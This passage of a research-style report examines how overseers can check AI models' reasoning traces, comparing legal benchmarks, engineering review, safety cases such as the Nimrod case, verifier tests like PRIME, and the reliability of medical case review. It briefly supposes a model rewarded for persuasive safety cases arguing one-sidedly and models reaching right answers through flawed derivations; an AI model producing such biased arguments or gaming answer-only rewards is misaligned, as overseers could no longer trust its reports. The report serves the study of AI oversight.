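They labelled conclusions separately, so a right answer that follows from a false premise has its own category. A trace's soundness is the share of its premises that are free of error. A trace counts as fully correct only if every premise is sound and the final answer is right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 78.4% for soundness and gave the right answer 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its traces were fully correct. These figures imply that about 40% of its right answers came from traces with at least one unsound premise. Misinterpretation was the most common fault.

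Some of those faults were probably marking errors. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the full set, after comparing it with human markers on traces from four other models. It identified 84% to 91% of the faulty premises, depending on which model wrote the trace, and accepted 86% to 94% of the sound ones. If its mistakes are independent, a flawless trace with five premises has only a 48% to 73% chance of passing. Human markers who read GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 30 questions found 60% right and 50% fully correct, a gap of 10 points. On all 175 questions, the gap was 31 points when GPT-4o did the marking.

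In one published example, Marla moves to Denver for a two-year course and may stay to work there. The law treats people as domiciled where they live and intend to remain indefinitely. A model wrote that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous", then correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado because she had no definite plans to leave. The automatic marker labelled the remark about ambiguity a misinterpretation, but Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they explain the answer.

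### Training models to use the four-part form

*Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to teach small models to reason in the order of issue, rule, application and conclusion. A stronger model first writes solutions in this form for the small model to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewards the small model for using the structure. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on bar exam questions from 47.9% to 58.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to the four-part form rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general.

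They also conclude that finding the right law is the main obstacle. But when they gave the model the correct legal passage, accuracy rose only to 61.5%, which suggests that applying the rule remains difficult.

A structural reward can confirm that a trace has an application section, but not that the application is right. *LEGO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the four-part form guides the procedure but does not model reasoning across several connected legal rules. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations in this form mostly capture surface structure. *PLawBench* and *PRBench* instead use criteria that legal experts wrote for each question.

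### Separating reasoning from content and style

For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, based on questions from their own work, and 19,356 criteria for marking the responses. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. The 500 legal tasks use eight categories of criteria, which mark quite different things:

| Category | What a good response does | Mainly marks |
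|---|---|---|
| Application of law to the facts | Works out what the law requires or permits in this situation | Reasoning |
| Handling uncertainty | States assumptions, asks for missing facts or sets out alternatives | Reasoning |
| Legal accuracy | States the applicable law correctly and completely | Content |
| Procedural correctness | Gets deadlines and formal requirements right | Content |
| Supplemental insight | Adds other relevant principles, defences or exceptions | Content |
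| Practical utility | Gives next steps, checklists or examples | Usefulness |
| Risk and ethical disclosure | Points out limitations and adds disclaimers where needed | Usefulness |
| Instruction following | Suits the answer to the reader and the request | Style |

A response can therefore earn much of its score without applying the law well. The judge also grades only the final response, so it misses errors that the model made in its reasoning trace and later dropped.

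Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. A typical legal task has 17 criteria, so about one per task would be open to dispute. Experts agreed less on whether a response met a criterion. Over 101 tasks, kappa was 0.59 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert would, but that is modest agreement for criteria meant to be objective. These figures combine all the categories, and agreement on the reasoning criteria alone could be lower.

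When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model scored 50% on the legal tasks. In early December 2026, Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, listed Muse Spark 1.3 first with 61.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 58.8%. Some of the most capable models scored much lower. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0%, though at a lower effort setting than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1%, below the 48.6% of OpenAI's much older o3. It seems unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra reasons worse about law than o3. The ranking may depend partly on how much optional material each model includes in its answers.

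*PLAWBENCH*, by Shi and colleagues, separates reasoning from content more clearly. The benchmark has 850 questions from Chinese legal practice and about 12,500 rubric items, and 39 legal experts worked on it. Most questions ask for a case analysis, which gets separate marks for its conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, with the most weight on reasoning. GPT-5.2, the best of 24 models overall, scored 88% on facts, 70% on conclusions, 60% on reasoning and 49% on statutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest reasoning score, 65%. The version presented at ICML in 2026 covers 27 models and again reports that none performed strongly.

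The separate marks show why a response lost points. One question concerned a couple who divorced on paper, continued to live together and then disputed lottery winnings. A judge without a rubric gave the response 76.5 out of 80, while a judge with the rubric gave it 49. Of the 31 marks it lost under the rubric, 15 were for statutes, 10 for facts and only 6 for reasoning, so the low total mostly reflected missing content.

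To choose an AI judge, Shi and colleagues had three experts grade each response in a sample. Gemini 3 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for client consultations. A judge whose marks correlate highly with the experts' could still give higher marks than they do.

### When a different argument is also sound

A judgment records one way to decide a case. Another lawyer might reason well and reach a different result, or the same result for different reasons. A grader using a rubric built from that judgment could mark down a sound argument just because the court did not use it.

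To limit this problem, Lee and colleagues excluded criminal cases and civil cases with terms such as "negligence rate", where judges have discretion over the outcome. They told the lawyers to give credit for covering an issue if the trace made a legally equivalent argument. They also did not grade citations, because they had found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers attached to the same rule, while each judgment cited only one or two of them.

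Even so, eight of the ten points depend on reaching the court's conclusions. A trace that covers every issue with good arguments but reaches a different conclusion from the court on each one would score 2. Under *Vavilov*, a judge could uphold that reasoning as reasonable. The reasons of the two dissenters in *Pepa* would also score badly against a rubric built from the majority's reasons.

Coverage marks are fairer because the tree includes both sides' arguments, whichever side won. But a trace gets no credit for a good argument that neither side raised.

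Rubrics written by experts have a similar weakness. In the lottery case, the response analysed a receipt as the product of fraud and lost marks for not considering a major misunderstanding, a different legal ground. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legal reasoning seldom has one correct answer, yet they give credit for reasoning only if it follows a correct logical sequence. This requirement lowered the reasoning scores of leading models by roughly 6% to 8%. Models may have lost some of those marks for sound reasoning presented in an unexpected order.

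Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that good legal reasoning need not follow an official procedure. They told models to follow the stages that officials use in insider-trading cases. DeepSeek-R1's recall fell from 65.8% to 58.6%, and its score from the model judge fell from 94.8 to 62.7. The judge's scores fell for five of the seven reasoning models, although GPT-4o and all the specialist legal models improved. Models generally did better when they planned their own steps. Legal experts who examined the traces found that the prescribed stages could lead to real errors. In one case about a trade made in 2007, DeepSeek-R1 cited the correct version of the securities law without these stages, but cited the 2019 version when it followed them.

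A more direct test would use cases where the judges disagreed. Researchers could build a rubric from the majority's reasons, score the dissent against it, and ask lawyers who don't know the outcome to grade both opinions. None of these projects appears to have tried this. For now, an overseer could report a trace's coverage of the issues separately from its agreement with the court, and ask a lawyer to read any trace that covers the issues but reaches a different result.

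## What does engineering review check, and can it be applied to AI?

Engineers often can't test a design fully until people already depend on it. Nobody can load a bridge before someone has built it, and a collapse is a terrible way to find a mistake. Engineers therefore review one another's work on paper first. Four common practices ask different things of a single step:

| Practice | What the reviewer asks about a step | Redo the work or read it? |
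|---|---|---|
| Independent check of calculations | Does a separate analysis give a comparable result? | Redo |
| Staged design review | Is this work complete and sound enough for the next stage to begin? | Read |
| Code inspection | Does this piece of logic do what the specification requires? | Read |
| Safety case review | Does the evidence support the claim? | Read |

An overseer of AI can likewise have a second model either solve the problem again or read the first model's reasoning trace.

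### Doing the calculations twice

In the early 1970s, bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) describes how the British government changed its approval process after these failures and the inquiry that followed. Officials would still examine a design's criteria and methods, but instead of examining its computations, they would require a certificate that someone independent had checked them.

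How independent the checker must be depends on the structure. These examples come from an earlier version of the same document, Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2021):

| Category | Examples | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span under 5 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | A single span of 5 to 20 m, crossing at a fairly square angle | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
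| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, which may work for the same organization |
| 3 | A span over 50 m, a movable bridge, an unconventional design, or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A team from another organization, which the approving authority must accept |

A small structure that departs from the usual standards typically moves up to category 2.

The checkers build their own model of the structure and analyse it without seeing the designer's calculation sheets. They may use a different method. The two sides can compare results as they go, and they refer unresolved disagreements to the approving authority. The checkers also confirm that the drawings match the calculations. The 2025 version, which National Highways has since replaced, kept these rules.

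Suppose a beam rests on supports at its two ends, spans 10 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be, is

$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{20 \times 10^2}{8} = 250 \text{ kN m}$$

where $w$ is the load per metre and $L$ the span. The designer divides by 10 instead of 8, a figure that engineers use for beams running over several supports, and gets 200. Someone reading the sheet could easily pass over such a familiar formula. A checker who starts afresh gets 250, and the two teams then look for the reason.

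The comparison shows that there is a mistake but not where it is. It also misses any mistake that both teams share. If the load should have been 25 kilonewtons per metre, the true answer is 312.5, but two teams that start from an agreed load of 20 will both get 250. Under the highway rules, checkers must report when the agreed basis of the design needs to change, so they have to read the assumptions as well as redo the calculations.

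Two AI models may share mistakes more often than two engineering firms do, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Checking work by redoing it also requires comparable results. Reviewers can easily compare two calculated bending moments, but legal opinions are harder to compare because two sound ones can differ on almost every line.

### Criteria for starting the next stage

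NASA reviews a project at several points and sets two lists of criteria for each review. Entrance criteria are the tasks and documents that a team must complete before the review can begin, according to NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria*. Success criteria are the conditions that reviewers must be satisfied the project has met before it moves on. Under NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, a project passes a preliminary design review before it starts detailed design, and a critical design review before it starts full-scale fabrication and testing.

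To enter the critical design review, a team must have dealt with the problems that earlier reviewers raised, or have a timely plan for doing so. The team also supplies a list of every single point failure, meaning a part whose failure alone would make the system fail, with the effects of each and the reason for accepting it. The reviewers then apply 20 success criteria. Some are largely matters of fact, such as whether engineers have completed the analyses of loads, stress and fracture. Others call for judgment, such as whether the design meets its requirements with "adequate margins" and whether the cost estimates are "credible".

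Reviewers could easily disagree about what is adequate. NASA's Goddard centre supplements its criteria with sample factors for judging whether a project meets them (*GSFC-STD-1001A*). The physicians who revised the IDEA tool similarly described what earns each mark.

Some of these criteria would suit a reasoning trace well. A NASA team has to mark clearly any decisions it has not yet made and say how and when it will make them. A model could do the same with facts it has assumed. At the preliminary review, the team must show that any design reused from an earlier project is appropriate for the new one. The tribunal in *Pepa* failed a similar test when it relied on old cases without explaining why they applied.

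Reviewing work in stages matters most when an AI agent works on a long task. An overseer could pause the agent after it has listed the facts and its plan, and let it act only if both are acceptable. An overseer who reads the complete trace only afterwards might find an error too late to prevent the damage.

### Reading a program line by line

Code inspection comes closest to the line-by-line marking that Lightman and colleagues used for mathematics. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a procedure that IBM had used on large and small software projects. A team usually has four members: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project.

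After an overview, each member studies the material alone. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, explains the designer's work in their own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions. The moderator records the type and severity of each error they find, and the meeting continues. The team does not look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. The author fixes the errors later, and the moderator confirms that each one is resolved. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

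Code inspection is slow. Fagan suggests inspecting about 150 lines of systems software an hour, in sessions of no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.

He defines an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving expected or specified results. Inspectors can use this definition to check each step only because the programmers have a specification to check it against. A doctor's reasoning about chest pain has no such specification.

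Fagan's checklists might transfer more easily. One sample has 14 questions about missing logic, four about wrong logic and one about unnecessary logic. Inspectors also study which kinds of error recent inspections found most often, so they know where to look. An overseer could keep a similar list of what a particular model tends to leave out, and update it as the model changes.

Fagan reports that inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own tests found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. Most of the errors in logic were omissions. This was only one program, described by the method's advocate, and the total excludes errors that nobody noticed. Still, it is a better record than most of the reasoning rubrics have, because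 later tests and use independently measured what the reviewers had missed.

### Linking claims to evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

Suppose an aircraft has fuel pipes and a very hot air pipe in the same bay. Its safety case argues that any one of three defences would prevent a disastrous fire:

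| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A fuel fire in the bay will not destroy the aircraft | Claims 2, 3 and 4 | Only claim 2 gives it any support |
| 2. Fuel does not leak into the bay | No reports of leaks there in five years | Some support, though crews may miss small leaks |
| 3. Leaked fuel cannot reach the hot pipe | Original drawings, which show insulation around the pipe | Gap: the drawings are 30 years old, and nobody has inspected the insulation since |
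| 4. The automatic extinguishers would put out a fire | A certificate showing that they passed their tests | Gap: no extinguisher covers this bay |

The drawings and the certificate are genuine, so a reviewer who only confirms that each claim has a document behind it would approve the whole argument. The faults lie in the inferences from the documents to the claims. Under *Joiner*, judges can exclude an expert for a similar gap between data and conclusion. The reviewer can't tell from the safety case alone that the extinguisher is missing, but a mechanic who works on the aircraft could point it out immediately.

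*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) classifies faulty reasoning found in a survey of real safety arguments. Its categories include circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence, and it was written for safety engineers without formal training in logic. Such a list can serve as step-level criteria because each fallacy is a reason to reject one inference. But a reviewer who knows every fallacy could still miss the gap in claim 4, because it is an error about the aircraft.

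### The Nimrod safety case

The example resembles a real disaster. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and the automatic fire suppression system didn't cover. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had recently drawn up a safety case for the fleet, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

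The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that it was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

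Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, discussed the safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said it did not properly resolve 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

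He also listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many of the cases were "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to argue that a system was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove had heard much the same complaint, that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

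Defenders of safety cases reply that these are failures of practice. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when engineers use them properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", making them shorter, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. That December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, also warned of traps such as writing a safety case just to produce a document, or trusting a weak argument because its diagram is complicated. He and his colleague John McDermid recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" and pointing out where they are not. Kelly added that a good safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it.

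The reply is a persuasive defence of careful safety cases, but it concedes that the format does not guard against a writer who already believes the conclusion. A model rewarded for convincing safety arguments would have a similar bias, and it could produce safety cases much faster. Kelly's challenger would then be essential. An overseer could give that role to a second model, which would try to show that the system is unsafe and be rewarded only for problems that engineers confirm.

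### Can confidence be a number?

Safety engineers also disagree about whether to put a number on their confidence in an argument. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper assessment of risk requires such a number. A claim that a system rarely fails means little if the evidence leaves serious doubt about whether the claim is true.

Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible result as evidence, rather than an experiment or a study of past cases. They also showed that the methods can give implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

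The aircraft example shows one difficulty. Suppose a reviewer who has not yet noticed the gaps is 90% sure of each of claims 2, 3 and 4. Fire destroys the aircraft only if all three are wrong. If errors in the claims are independent, the confidence in claim 1 is

$$1 - (0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.999$$

But age could make all three claims wrong together, because pipes begin to leak, insulation cracks and extinguishers stop working. If the three always fail together, confidence in claim 1 is only 0.9, and the chance that it is wrong is 100 times as high as if they failed independently. The reviewer's three estimates are the same in both cases.

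Multiplying the scores, as some process reward models do, would give 0.73, because this treats every claim as essential. An overseer therefore needs to know how the steps of an argument support one another before combining their scores. The combined score also depends on an assumption about shared causes, which someone has to justify separately.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models notice a faulty derivation behind a correct answer. In its simplest example, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which happens to be the area as well. With a radius of 3, the same method would give $6\pi$ instead of $9\pi$. An independent checker who recalculated the area would also get $4\pi$, so only someone who reads the derivation can find the mistake.

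Such "lucky guesses" are common. Experts marked models' answers to 2,500 science and engineering questions and found that 17% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

To build the test, Wang and colleagues started with more than 7 million problems from university textbooks and exams. They kept those with a single answer that at least one leading model could reproduce, and had various models solve them. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each solution eight times, and the researchers discarded any that got the same verdict every time, to keep only the harder cases. Eighteen experts labelled the resulting 2,530 solutions for whether the final answer was right and whether sound reasoning led to it.

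The models under test, called verifiers, received the question, the reference answer and the full solution. They were instructed to presume the derivation was correct unless they found a fundamental error, much as a Canadian court requires the challenger to show a serious flaw.

| Verifier | Accuracy on the final answer | Accuracy on answer and derivation together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% |
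| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, built to check answers | 88.7% | 73.3% |

Models that reasoned before giving a verdict generally did much better on derivations. Wang and colleagues also reported results for eight verifiers on the lucky guesses alone. CompassVerifier caught 5% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight, caught 46%. The 46% is partly due to how the solutions were selected, since the test contains only those on which GPT-OSS-120B had wavered. The leading models in the table were not among the eight, and newer ones would probably do better still.

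### Rewarding the derivation as well as the answer

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-OSS-120B to train other models. A solution earned the reward

$$R = O \times C$$

where $O$ is 1 if the final answer is right and $C$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the derivation. Both are otherwise 0, so a lucky guess earns nothing. For comparison, they trained the same models on $O$ alone. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

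| Test | Trained on the answer only | Trained on answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 21.6% | 30.7% |
| Beyond-AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 41.3% | 31.6% |

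The average score rose by 3.9 points for the larger model and by 4.6 points for the smaller one, which improved on all seven tests. This is encouraging because the verifier provided a useful training signal even though it misses more than half of the lucky guesses. But the larger model lost almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, the test that covers the most disciplines. Wang and colleagues call the gains consistent and do not explain the drop.

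All seven tests also score final answers, so they show that checking derivations helped the models get more answers right, but not how many of the trained models' derivations were sound. A second group of experts could have measured this by marking a sample of derivations from before and after training.

*PRIME* provides less evidence about engineering than its full title, which mentions engineering, might suggest. The initial pool included engineering problems, but the published scores cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with no separate figure for engineering. Each problem has one correct answer, whereas a bridge designer has to choose the loads, materials and method of analysis, and may find several acceptable designs. A verifier in *PRIME* also gives one verdict on the whole derivation instead of scoring each step.

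There is much less direct evidence on design checking, hazard analysis and safety-case review. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) tested whether language models could find reasons to doubt the claims in safety cases for two systems. The models found some problems that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones. These results are early, and two systems are too few to show how often a model would miss a fatal gap.

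A stronger test would give models and experienced engineers the same safety cases, with gaps planted by other engineers, and count the gaps each group missed and the false alarms it raised. The safety cases would have to be unpublished, because a model that spotted the fire risk in the Nimrod safety case might have read about the crash.

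## Do professionals judge the reasoning or the result?

Professional standards can be used to check the steps of an AI's reasoning only if reviewers ignore how the case turned out. In experiments, people rate the same decision as worse when it ends badly, even when they believe the outcome should not count. Practising doctors also rate identical care as worse when the patient's injury is permanent. Doctors who review real hospital records disagree so often about colleagues' errors that a single review is weak evidence about any one patient's care.

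### What the law asks of a doctor

The standard of care is the conduct the law requires of a competent professional in the circumstances. The leading English case began in 1954, when John Bolam entered a London psychiatric hospital, as MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021) recounts. He suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the staff gave without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors thought such precautions necessary and many others did not, according to PolyU's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. The hospital won *Bolam* (1957) after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

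Critics thought this let doctors set their own standard. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, tightened the test in *Bolitho* (1997). A two-year-old with breathing difficulties had died after a doctor failed to come because her pager battery was low (*Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*). She testified that she would not have put a tube into the child's windpipe even if she had come, and another doctor agreed. The Lords held that a court can reject a body of medical opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible" (isurv, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend logically. The judges expected courts to reject expert opinion only rarely, and the child's mother lost the case.

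American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved a new restatement of malpractice law (Practical Neurology, *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report*, 2025). It defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (epocrates, *Malpractice*, 2025). Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls this a fundamental shift because the older rule let professionals alone set their own legal standard. Custom still counts as evidence, but the American Law Institute now accepts that a jury can sometimes override it if it falls short of contemporary standards. Each state decides whether to adopt the new rule.

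Under *Bolitho*, the court examines the expert witnesses' reasoning rather than the doctor's. The doctor in that case never went to see the child, so she had no bedside reasoning to examine. A doctor who guesses can meet the standard if the guess matches what a responsible body of colleagues would have done. A Canadian judge applying *Vavilov*, by contrast, reads the reasons the official gave. The malpractice tests are therefore better suited to checking the action a model recommends than the steps that led to it.

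### When respectable doctors disagree

Suppose ten specialists consider a patient with a mild head injury. Seven would order a scan at once, and three would send the patient home with a list of warning signs. The treating doctor sends the patient home.

| Standard | What it asks | Verdict on sending the patient home |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* | Does a responsible body of doctors accept this? | Acceptable, since a minority can be a responsible body |
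| *Bolitho* | Can those doctors also defend their view logically? | Acceptable, unless the three cannot explain why the risk was worth taking |
| 2024 restatement | Do similar providers regard this as competent? | Probably acceptable if most of the seven would call it competent, but a jury decides |
| Script concordance scoring | How many panellists chose this answer? | 3/7, or 0.43 of the credit |
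| Majority vote of labellers | Did most experts choose this answer? | Wrong |

A developer who settles disagreements by majority vote would thus teach a model that a legally acceptable decision is an error. The restatement's wording suggests that it would be better to ask labellers whether a competent professional could have made the same decision. A specialist who would have ordered the scan can still say that a competent colleague might not have.

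Even so, the people who answer that question in court nearly always know that something went wrong, because patients rarely sue over care that turned out well.

### The same decision with a different ending

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can judge a decision without regard to its result. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

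They ran five experiments, varying the decisions and the way participants judged them:

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 higher |
| 4 | 29 | A doctor's decisions, from −30 to 30, and future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 higher |
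| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

The gambles give the clearest evidence because participants knew the odds and knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, so winning was not evidence of a good choice. Yet they gave a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

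Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no, but still rated decisions higher when they ended well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had rated the successes higher on average. The experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and, as its title indicates, also found that outcomes affected ratings.

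Students judging short stories might be easier to sway than specialists judging their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of each case, and none knew the study's purpose. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own view of reasonable and prudent practice, which is close to what a court would ask them.

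Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

Some of that shift could be sensible, because a case summary leaves things out and a reviewer might take a permanent injury as a sign that the anaesthetist missed something it did not mention. The anaesthesia cases don't rule out that explanation, as Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel does. Still, a shift of about 30 points seems too large to explain entirely by guesses about missing facts. It also means two honest experts could give opposite verdicts on the same care because one patient recovered and the other did not.

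### Reviewing hospital deaths

Hospitals in the United Kingdom use a method called Structured Judgement Review to make such verdicts more disciplined. A reviewer reads the record of a patient who died, comments explicitly on the quality of care and scores each phase, such as admission and initial care, as well as the care overall, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016). An overseer would want a similar reasoned verdict on each stage of a reasoning trace. *NHS 'Learning from Deaths' reports* found that, in the first year of a national programme on learning from deaths, half of the 222 English trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) mentioned using the method. The trusts attributed between 0% and 13% of deaths to problems in care, a range that may reflect differences in judgment as well as in care.

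A review of deaths can't hide the outcome from the reviewer, because every patient died. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 4,000 emergency admissions to English hospitals, including patients who survived. Seventy-nine doctors reviewed the admissions, and a second doctor reviewed 800 of them. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) used a related form of structured review, in which reviewers judged whether better care could have prevented each death. The table gives the reliability of a single review, where 1 is perfect.

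| What reviewers judged | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|
| Whether a death was preventable, UK hospitals | 0.27 |
| Whether a death was preventable, US hospitals | 0.23 |
| Treatment errors in emergency admissions | 0.131 |
| Overall quality of care in emergency admissions | 0.105 |
| All errors in emergency admissions | 0.026 |
| Errors of assessment, investigation or diagnosis in emergency admissions | 0.003 |

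The figure is lowest for the category closest to clinical reasoning, which is whether a doctor assessed and diagnosed a patient properly. In that category, one reviewer's judgment was almost useless for predicting a second reviewer's.

These statistics look worse when mistakes are rare. Reviewers found no error in about three-quarters of the admissions, and when most records are alike, even a few disagreements outweigh the real differences between them. But an overseer checking a capable model would face the same problem, because most of the model's steps would be sound.

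Reviewers seem to agree better about what happened than about whether someone should have prevented it. A Dutch study gives this finding in its title, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible, but the assessment of their preventability is not*. The reasons for disagreement remain unclear. Te (2021), in *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement*, tested whether reviewers' attitudes explained their verdicts in Bion's study and found that the attitudes measured had no significant influence.

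### Looking for missed diagnoses

The Safer Dx Instrument assesses reasoning more directly. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) defines a diagnostic error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence, whether or not the patient was harmed. The reviewer rates 11 statements about a primary care visit from 1 to 6, then gives an overall verdict. Several of the statements would make good step-level criteria, such as that the doctor did not act on "red flags" (features that predict serious disease), or that the information at the first assessment should have led to more tests or a referral.

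But four of the 11 statements refer to the final diagnosis, and the reviewer could read up to a year of later records to learn what it was. One of the four is that the doctor's first list of possible diagnoses included the final one. Ratings of that statement correlated at 0.80 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.74 for the statement about red flags and 0.75 for the one about further tests. A sensible list can leave out a rare disease that nobody had reason to suspect, so a reviewer rating this statement is partly judging the result.

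A physician using the instrument on 389 records reached the same verdict as an earlier study 84% of the time, finding 71% of the errors and clearing 90% of the other records. A second physician reviewed 30 of the records and agreed with the first on 83% of them. If each flagged a third of the records, kappa would be about 0.6, far higher than for the hospital reviews. But agreement was easier in this sample because a third of its records contained errors. Errors are rarer in ordinary practice, so more of the flags would be false. If one visit in 20 contained an error, about 27% of the flagged visits would contain one, compared with 78% in this sample.

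The earlier verdicts also came from doctors reading the records afterwards, so matching them does not prove that either set was free of hindsight, as Al-Mutairi and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, who used a revised version of the instrument, took the sensible precaution of reading each record in chronological order, starting with what doctors knew at admission.

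### Do more reviewers help?

Averaging independent reviews makes scores more reliable. If one review has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ reviews has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

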